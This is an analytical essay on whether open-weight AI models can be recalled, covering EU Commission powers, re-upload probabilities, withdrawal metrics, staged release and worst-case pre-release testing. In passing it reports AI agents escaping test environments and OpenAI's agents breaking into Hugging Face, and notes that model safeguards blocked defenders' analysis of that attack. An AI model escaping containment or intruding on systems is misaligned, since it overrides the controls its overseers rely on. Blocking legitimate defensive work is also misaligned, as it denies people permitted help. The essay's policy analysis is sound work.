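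Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one about safety, security and the monitoring of models after release, and the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission may evaluate a model itself, and if it finds serious concerns, it can request measures to reduce the risk. According to Arab 48, the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. It has not named the companies, so a request under Article 93 could also have stayed confidential.

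*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could withdraw or "even recall" models in extreme cases. He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents. The incidents involved hosted models, which are technically simple to withdraw, so withdrawing or recalling them would not have tested what a recall means for downloaded weights.

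### Can released weights be recalled?

Many researchers say that an open-weight model can't be recalled. Özcan and colleagues write that such models have "no undo button". NTIA concluded in 2024 that developers can't rescind access to weights they have published, and Casper and colleagues found no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing existing copies. The technology writer Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, says published weights spread around the world within minutes. He argues that a US ban would therefore stop only law-abiding companies and researchers.

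MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things that determined criminals can still get. A ban would remove the model from mainstream services, and most companies and casual users would not look for it elsewhere. This is a reasonable case for delisting, but it doesn't resolve Peng's concern about determined users, who may be the most dangerous.

Drupal's founder accepts that a developer can't withdraw every copy, and would assign duties based on what each party controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, platforms for a file's origin and integrity, companies for the products they build, and users for deliberate misuse. He would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

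A legal duty to recall every copy could amount to a ban on open-weight models, because no developer could fulfil it. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma raise this objection to California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties that continued after release, though developers can't update copies in other people's hands. A duty to remove official pages, notify known recipients and publish hashes would avoid that problem, since a developer can do all three.

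Staged release moves most of the effort to the period before a recall becomes impossible. A developer might first offer the model only through its own servers, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if no serious problem appears. Similarly, meat plants must hold a batch until the test results arrive. Solaiman and colleagues note that the developer can still block users or shut down misuse at the first stage.

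Waiting has drawbacks, and a short delay may not reveal much. NTIA cites research suggesting that substantial studies of a model's effects on society generally take weeks or months, and sometimes years. Vetted researchers can also leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA.

In more technical forms of staged release, a developer could keep some of a model's layers on its own servers and give users the rest. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, and that sending data back and forth slows the model down. The developer could also encrypt the weights so that they work only on inputs it has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion.

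Few developers seem to have adopted staged deployment or tools for tracing a model after release. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025, along with several popular image and video generators, and found no mention of either practice, although some developers may have used them without saying so. Even a cautious developer can't stop another company from publishing a similar model with much less testing.

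## What is a completion rate worth when any surviving copy can be copied again?

A 95% completion rate removes about 95% of the remaining harm for most physical products, but it may hardly affect the supply of a model's weights, because people can make any number of new copies from one that survives. The rate's usefulness depends on whether each deletion reduces the harm or the harm continues until almost no copies are left.

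### When harm falls with every repair

Suppose a firm has sold 10,000 faulty heaters, all equally dangerous and used equally often. Repairing 9,500 of them should prevent about 95% of the fires they would otherwise cause. The harm is proportional because each repair removes the same amount of danger, however many faulty heaters remain.

The completion rate overstates how much risk a recall has removed if the least responsive owners face the highest risk. In a hypothetical recall of 10,000 cars, 1,000 old cars are each ten times as dangerous as the other 9,000. If the 500 cars left unrepaired are all old, they carry 26% of the original risk, so a 95% completion rate has removed only 74% of it. If the 500 are all newer cars, the same rate removes 97%. The Takata recalls were closer to the worse case, because older inflators were more dangerous and owners of older cars were less likely to respond.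 If some unrepaired products are no longer in use, less risk remains than the completion rate suggests.

### The chance of a re-upload

Some of the harm from a withdrawn model is threshold harm, which remains possible until the number of copies is close to zero.

An example with invented numbers shows how close. A withdrawn model has 20,000 copies, each with a different holder, and 95% of the holders delete theirs, leaving 1,000. If each remaining holder independently re-uploads the file with probability p, the chance of at least one re-upload is:

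1 − (1 − p)^1000

The chance that one holder does not re-upload the file is (1 − p), and raising it to the power of 1,000 gives the chance that none of the 1,000 holders do. If p is 0.001, the chance of at least one re-upload is about 63%. The table repeats the calculation for other completion rates and for a higher value of p.

| Copies deleted | Copies left | Chance of a re-upload if p = 0.001 | Chance of a re-upload if p = 0.01 |
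|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 7,800 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 2,000 | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 99.975% | 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |

If p is 0.01, keeping the chance below 5% allows only five surviving copies, a completion rate of 99.975%. If p is 0.001, it allows 51 copies, or 99.745%. Real recalls rarely come close to either rate. Consumers responded to household recalls at a rate of about 6% after a press release and 50% with direct notice, and US car makers repaired 61% of recalled vehicles by the fifth quarter.

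Deletions barely change the chance of a re-upload until few copies remain, but the expected number of re-uploads falls in proportion to the copies deleted. If p is 0.001, that number falls from 20 to one when holders delete 95% of the copies. A platform can remove one new page more easily than 20, so the deletions have some value even though a re-upload remains likely.

### Do holders act independently?

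The formula assumes that holders decide separately and are all equally likely to re-upload the file. Neither assumption is realistic.

Holders who want to preserve a model are less likely to delete it. Suppose 40 of the 20,000 holders are enthusiasts who each have a 50% chance of re-uploading the model, and the rest would never re-upload it. The average probability is still 0.001. If 19,000 of the others delete their copies, all 40 enthusiasts are among the remaining 1,000 holders, and a re-upload is practically certain. The formula's 63% is far too low here, for the same reason the 95% figure was too high for the old cars.

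Holders also influence one another. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes the transfer of more than 5,000 banned Civitai models to Hugging Face as a coordinated effort. In a group like this, one organiser can upload copies for members who would never have done so themselves.

A shared influence can also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody cares about the withdrawn model and p is 0, and a 50% chance that the model becomes sought after and p rises to 0.002. The average is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one re-upload from 1,000 copies falls from 63% to 43%. If one re-upload happens, more are likely to follow.

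The value of p also depends on the period it covers. If each surviving copy has a 0.001 probability of being re-uploaded each month, 1,000 copies make a re-upload almost certain within a year. The number of private copies may also grow during that time.

Nobody seems to have measured p for any model. Several withdrawn models reappeared online, but journalists are more likely to write about models that people wanted to keep, so these cases don't show how often re-uploads follow a typical withdrawal. The arithmetic is useful for working out how high a completion rate would have to be, but not for forecasting what will happen to a particular model.

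### Three aims of a withdrawal

A developer that withdraws an open-weight model may be trying to stop new supply, reduce ordinary use, or deny the model to a determined holder. A single completion rate does not distinguish between these aims.

Delisting serves the first aim by ending downloads from the pages most people use. Closing hosted services serves the second by cutting off people who can't or don't want to run the model themselves. Some people with a private copy may also switch to a replacement. But none of this stops a determined person who has saved the weights and has a computer that can run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that motivated people can still get a model that others have stored or rehosted.

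Partial withdrawal can therefore succeed at the first two aims and fail completely at the third. The three aims also affect one another. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential users into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Ordinary users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can remove them once and publish the result. If a withdrawal fails to stop one capable holder, that holder can resupply many ordinary users.

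If someone re-uploads a withdrawn model, how widely available it becomes again depends on where they post it. A copy on a major platform may soon replace the original, while one on an obscure forum may reach only people who are looking for it.

### Is anything short of total removal worthless?

If one copy is enough to restore the supply, a critic could argue that partial withdrawal only gives false reassurance. This is correct for threshold harm. If the main danger is a serious attack by a well-resourced group using the model, deleting 99% of copies offers little protection when that group has one of the rest.

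But many harms are closer to proportional. Each person who uses a model to make abusive images or run scams adds to the total, so fewer such users should mean less harm. The main question is whether ordinary users stop when a model becomes harder to get or go elsewhere.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that 33,804 (15%) of 221,304 files surveyed on Civitai before its ban were add-ons tailored to imitate real people. Users moved roughly 5,000 models to Hugging Face, which would be about 15% of those add-ons. If the two counts cover the same kind of file, most of the banned models did not reappear in that move.

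The share that survived in public is at least 15%, because people could have uploaded other models elsewhere. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, cites an archive and a guide to finding models deleted from Civitai. The 5,000 may also include the most popular models, in which case they would account for much more than 15% of use.

Evidence from a related case is less encouraging. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened after MrDeepfakes, a major site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025. The site closed within a week of a US House vote that made a federal ban on publishing such images almost certain.

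The researchers collected 48 weeks of activity from three other forums. They estimated what would have happened without the closure and the vote using a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other pornographic content on the same forum that had previously followed a similar trend. Posts of deepfakes and requests for them rose above the estimate, and the increase lasted, which suggests that many users moved to other sites.

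The study can't separate the effects of the closure from those of the new law, and activity on one of the forums had started rising before either. It also doesn't show that total activity was unchanged, because the three forums may have gained less than the closed site lost. MrDeepfakes was a website rather than a model, and someone who loses access to a large model may need expensive hardware to replace it, whereas joining another forum takes minutes. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that every download or user lost from one site is harm prevented.

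Partial withdrawal can also take a model away from people who use it for good purposes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading US models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack*. Security teams and businesses are more likely than criminals to obey a withdrawal notice. If only they respond, the completion rate rises while the harm stays the same, and defenders lose a useful tool.

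Partial withdrawal is worthwhile when ordinary misuse is a large part of the harm and the alternatives are worse or harder to use. It is much less useful when a similar model is easy to get.

### Five measures in place of one rate

A developer could report five separate measures after a withdrawal instead of a single completion rate.

| Measure | What to report | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted services closed | Services found, services closed and, if known, how many users each had | Services that nobody has found |
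| Listings removed | Pages found and pages removed, with the results of later searches | Altered copies and private groups |
| Known recipients contacted | Messages delivered, as a share of recipients on record | Anyone who got the file from someone else |
| Deletions confirmed | Deletions an auditor checked, with signed promises counted separately | Hidden backups |
| Time until a working re-upload | Days until a tested copy appears, and the sites searched | Private sharing |

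These five measures were chosen by judgement, not taken from an established standard. Hosted services and listings show progress in reducing supply and ordinary use. Contacts and deletions show how far the developer has reached existing holders. The time until a re-upload shows how long the withdrawal lasted.

The number of listings removed is a weak measure on its own. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified model whose uploader marketed it for cyberattacks. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in November the same uploader still had other models online with their safeguards removed. In July, the platform had more than 6,500 models labelled as modified in this way. A developer that reports one removal should therefore also search for similar models, and search again later.

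The last measure requires a working copy because a page with the right name may not contain the model. In 2026, someone published an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that detects personal information. The page installed software that stole data from Windows computers, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). It showed about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours before Hugging Face disabled it. Someone may have inflated that number to make the page look trustworthy, which is another reason not to use download counts as a denominator.

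If the developer finds no re-uploads, it should report where it looked and for how long. "None found on 40 sites in 90 days" is a result, but a copy could still appear later.

Averaging the five measures would hide the most useful information. In a hypothetical withdrawal, the developer gets eight of nine hosted services closed and 45 of 50 listings removed, and reaches 700 of 1,000 known recipients. An auditor confirms 120 deletions, and a working re-upload appears after three days. These results suggest that the withdrawal has reduced ordinary access but has not stopped determined users.

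### Which recall evidence fits each kind of release?

The usefulness of recall data depends on how the developer released the model. The pairings in the table and the conclusions drawn from them are judgements based on who controls the copies and whether the developer knows who holds them.

| Kind of release | Closest recall evidence | What it supports | Where no number is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
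| Hosted only | Shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | A developer can end access through services it controls within hours | Stolen weights, saved outputs and models trained on the answers |
| Gated to named recipients | Household recalls with direct notice (about 50%) and US vehicle recalls (61%) | Many recipients won't act, even if the developer can contact them all | Copies that recipients passed on, and deletions nobody checked |
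| Open download | Household recalls by press release (about 6%), withdrawn datasets and re-uploaded models | Most holders probably won't respond to a public notice | The share of copies deleted, and the chance that no working copy remains |

The 50% and 61% figures don't predict how recipients of a gated model would respond. Research institutions that signed a contract might respond better than car owners, particularly if they could lose access to future models. But they might have made backups or fine-tuned versions that they don't want to give up. A developer with no data of its own could reasonably plan for about half of its recipients to respond, as long as it labels that figure as an assumption and replaces it with actual results when it has them.

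The 6% household figure is even less suitable as an estimate for open downloads. It came from products with a known number of units and usually a refund, repair or replacement, while holders of a model may get nothing for deleting it. Some developers don't even have a partial list of holders. GLM-5.2's licence, for example, doesn't require registration. The 6% is a reason to doubt that a public notice will remove most copies, but multiplying it by a download count would be meaningless.

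### How much credit should withdrawal get?

Before releasing a model, a developer may estimate the harm it could cause and subtract the harm its safeguards would prevent. A plan to withdraw the model later should also lower this estimate, but by a different amount for each kind of harm.

For a hosted model, the developer can claim that the plan will end access through its own service if it has tested the shutdown and has a separate estimate for theft. For a gated model, it can claim that the plan will end downloads from its page, but it needs evidence to claim any deletions. For an open-weight model, it can claim a limited reduction in casual use if it has reason to think that platforms will cooperate and that users won't switch to an equivalent model. It should claim no reduction in the risk from determined holders. These limits are again judgements rather than findings from past withdrawals.

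In a hypothetical assessment, a developer expects an open-weight model to cause 400 incidents of casual misuse a year and estimates a 2% annual chance of a severe attack by a well-resourced group. It assumes it would discover a problem after six months and that withdrawing the model would then halve casual misuse. There would be 200 incidents before the withdrawal and 100 after it, so the annual total would fall by 25% rather than 50%.

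The estimated risk of a severe attack should stay at 2%, because the group could have saved a copy or could find a re-upload. A developer that assumed a 95% completion rate and cut the risk by the same percentage would get 0.1%, even though an attack would be no harder than before.

Even the assumption of six months may be optimistic, because the developer can't see most of what people do with the weights after releasing them. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs, such as misuse of similar hosted models and changes in public derivatives, but acknowledge that these don't fully replace what the developer can no longer see. If the developer finds out later, or never, the withdrawal plan deserves less credit or none.

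### What to settle before release

A developer should not publish a model's weights if releasing them would be acceptable only if the developer could get them back. Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by sorting models into three risk zones. Full release is acceptable in the lowest zone because the remaining risk is low for both the original model and any modified versions people might make. Models in the middle zone need restricted or staged release, and those in the highest should stay unreleased until a new evaluation. If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the highest zone, only platforms and others can still respond.

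The developer should therefore test the most dangerous version that a skilled user could make. This involves fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks or editing its weights, then measuring what it can do. Testing only the official version could understate the danger, because a few harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for dangerous capability should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because developers can't add controls to open weights later.

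Some safeguards are harder to remove than others. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, but a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes technical protections for open-weight models as immature overall.

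The developer should also check what people can already get elsewhere. If equally capable models are freely available, releasing another may add little risk, and withdrawing it later would remove little. But developers can use this comparison to justify a long series of releases that each seem harmless. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up, so developers should review the total risk as well as the risk each new release adds.

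The Chinese company Z.AI tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, and Z.AI published the weights on 28 August. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example, but Z.AI co-wrote their framework, so the assessment is not independent.

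The modified model that Hugging Face removed in October was a version of GLM-5.3. Stokel-Walker also reports that in a September test by Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were gone. The two-week delay gave Z.AI time to find problems and decide whether to publish, but it could not make the safeguards permanent.

A developer can also prepare for withdrawal before release by recording the files' hashes, agreeing on emergency contacts with platforms and choosing a suitable licence. These steps would speed up a withdrawal, but they can't compensate for a model that fails its worst-case tests.
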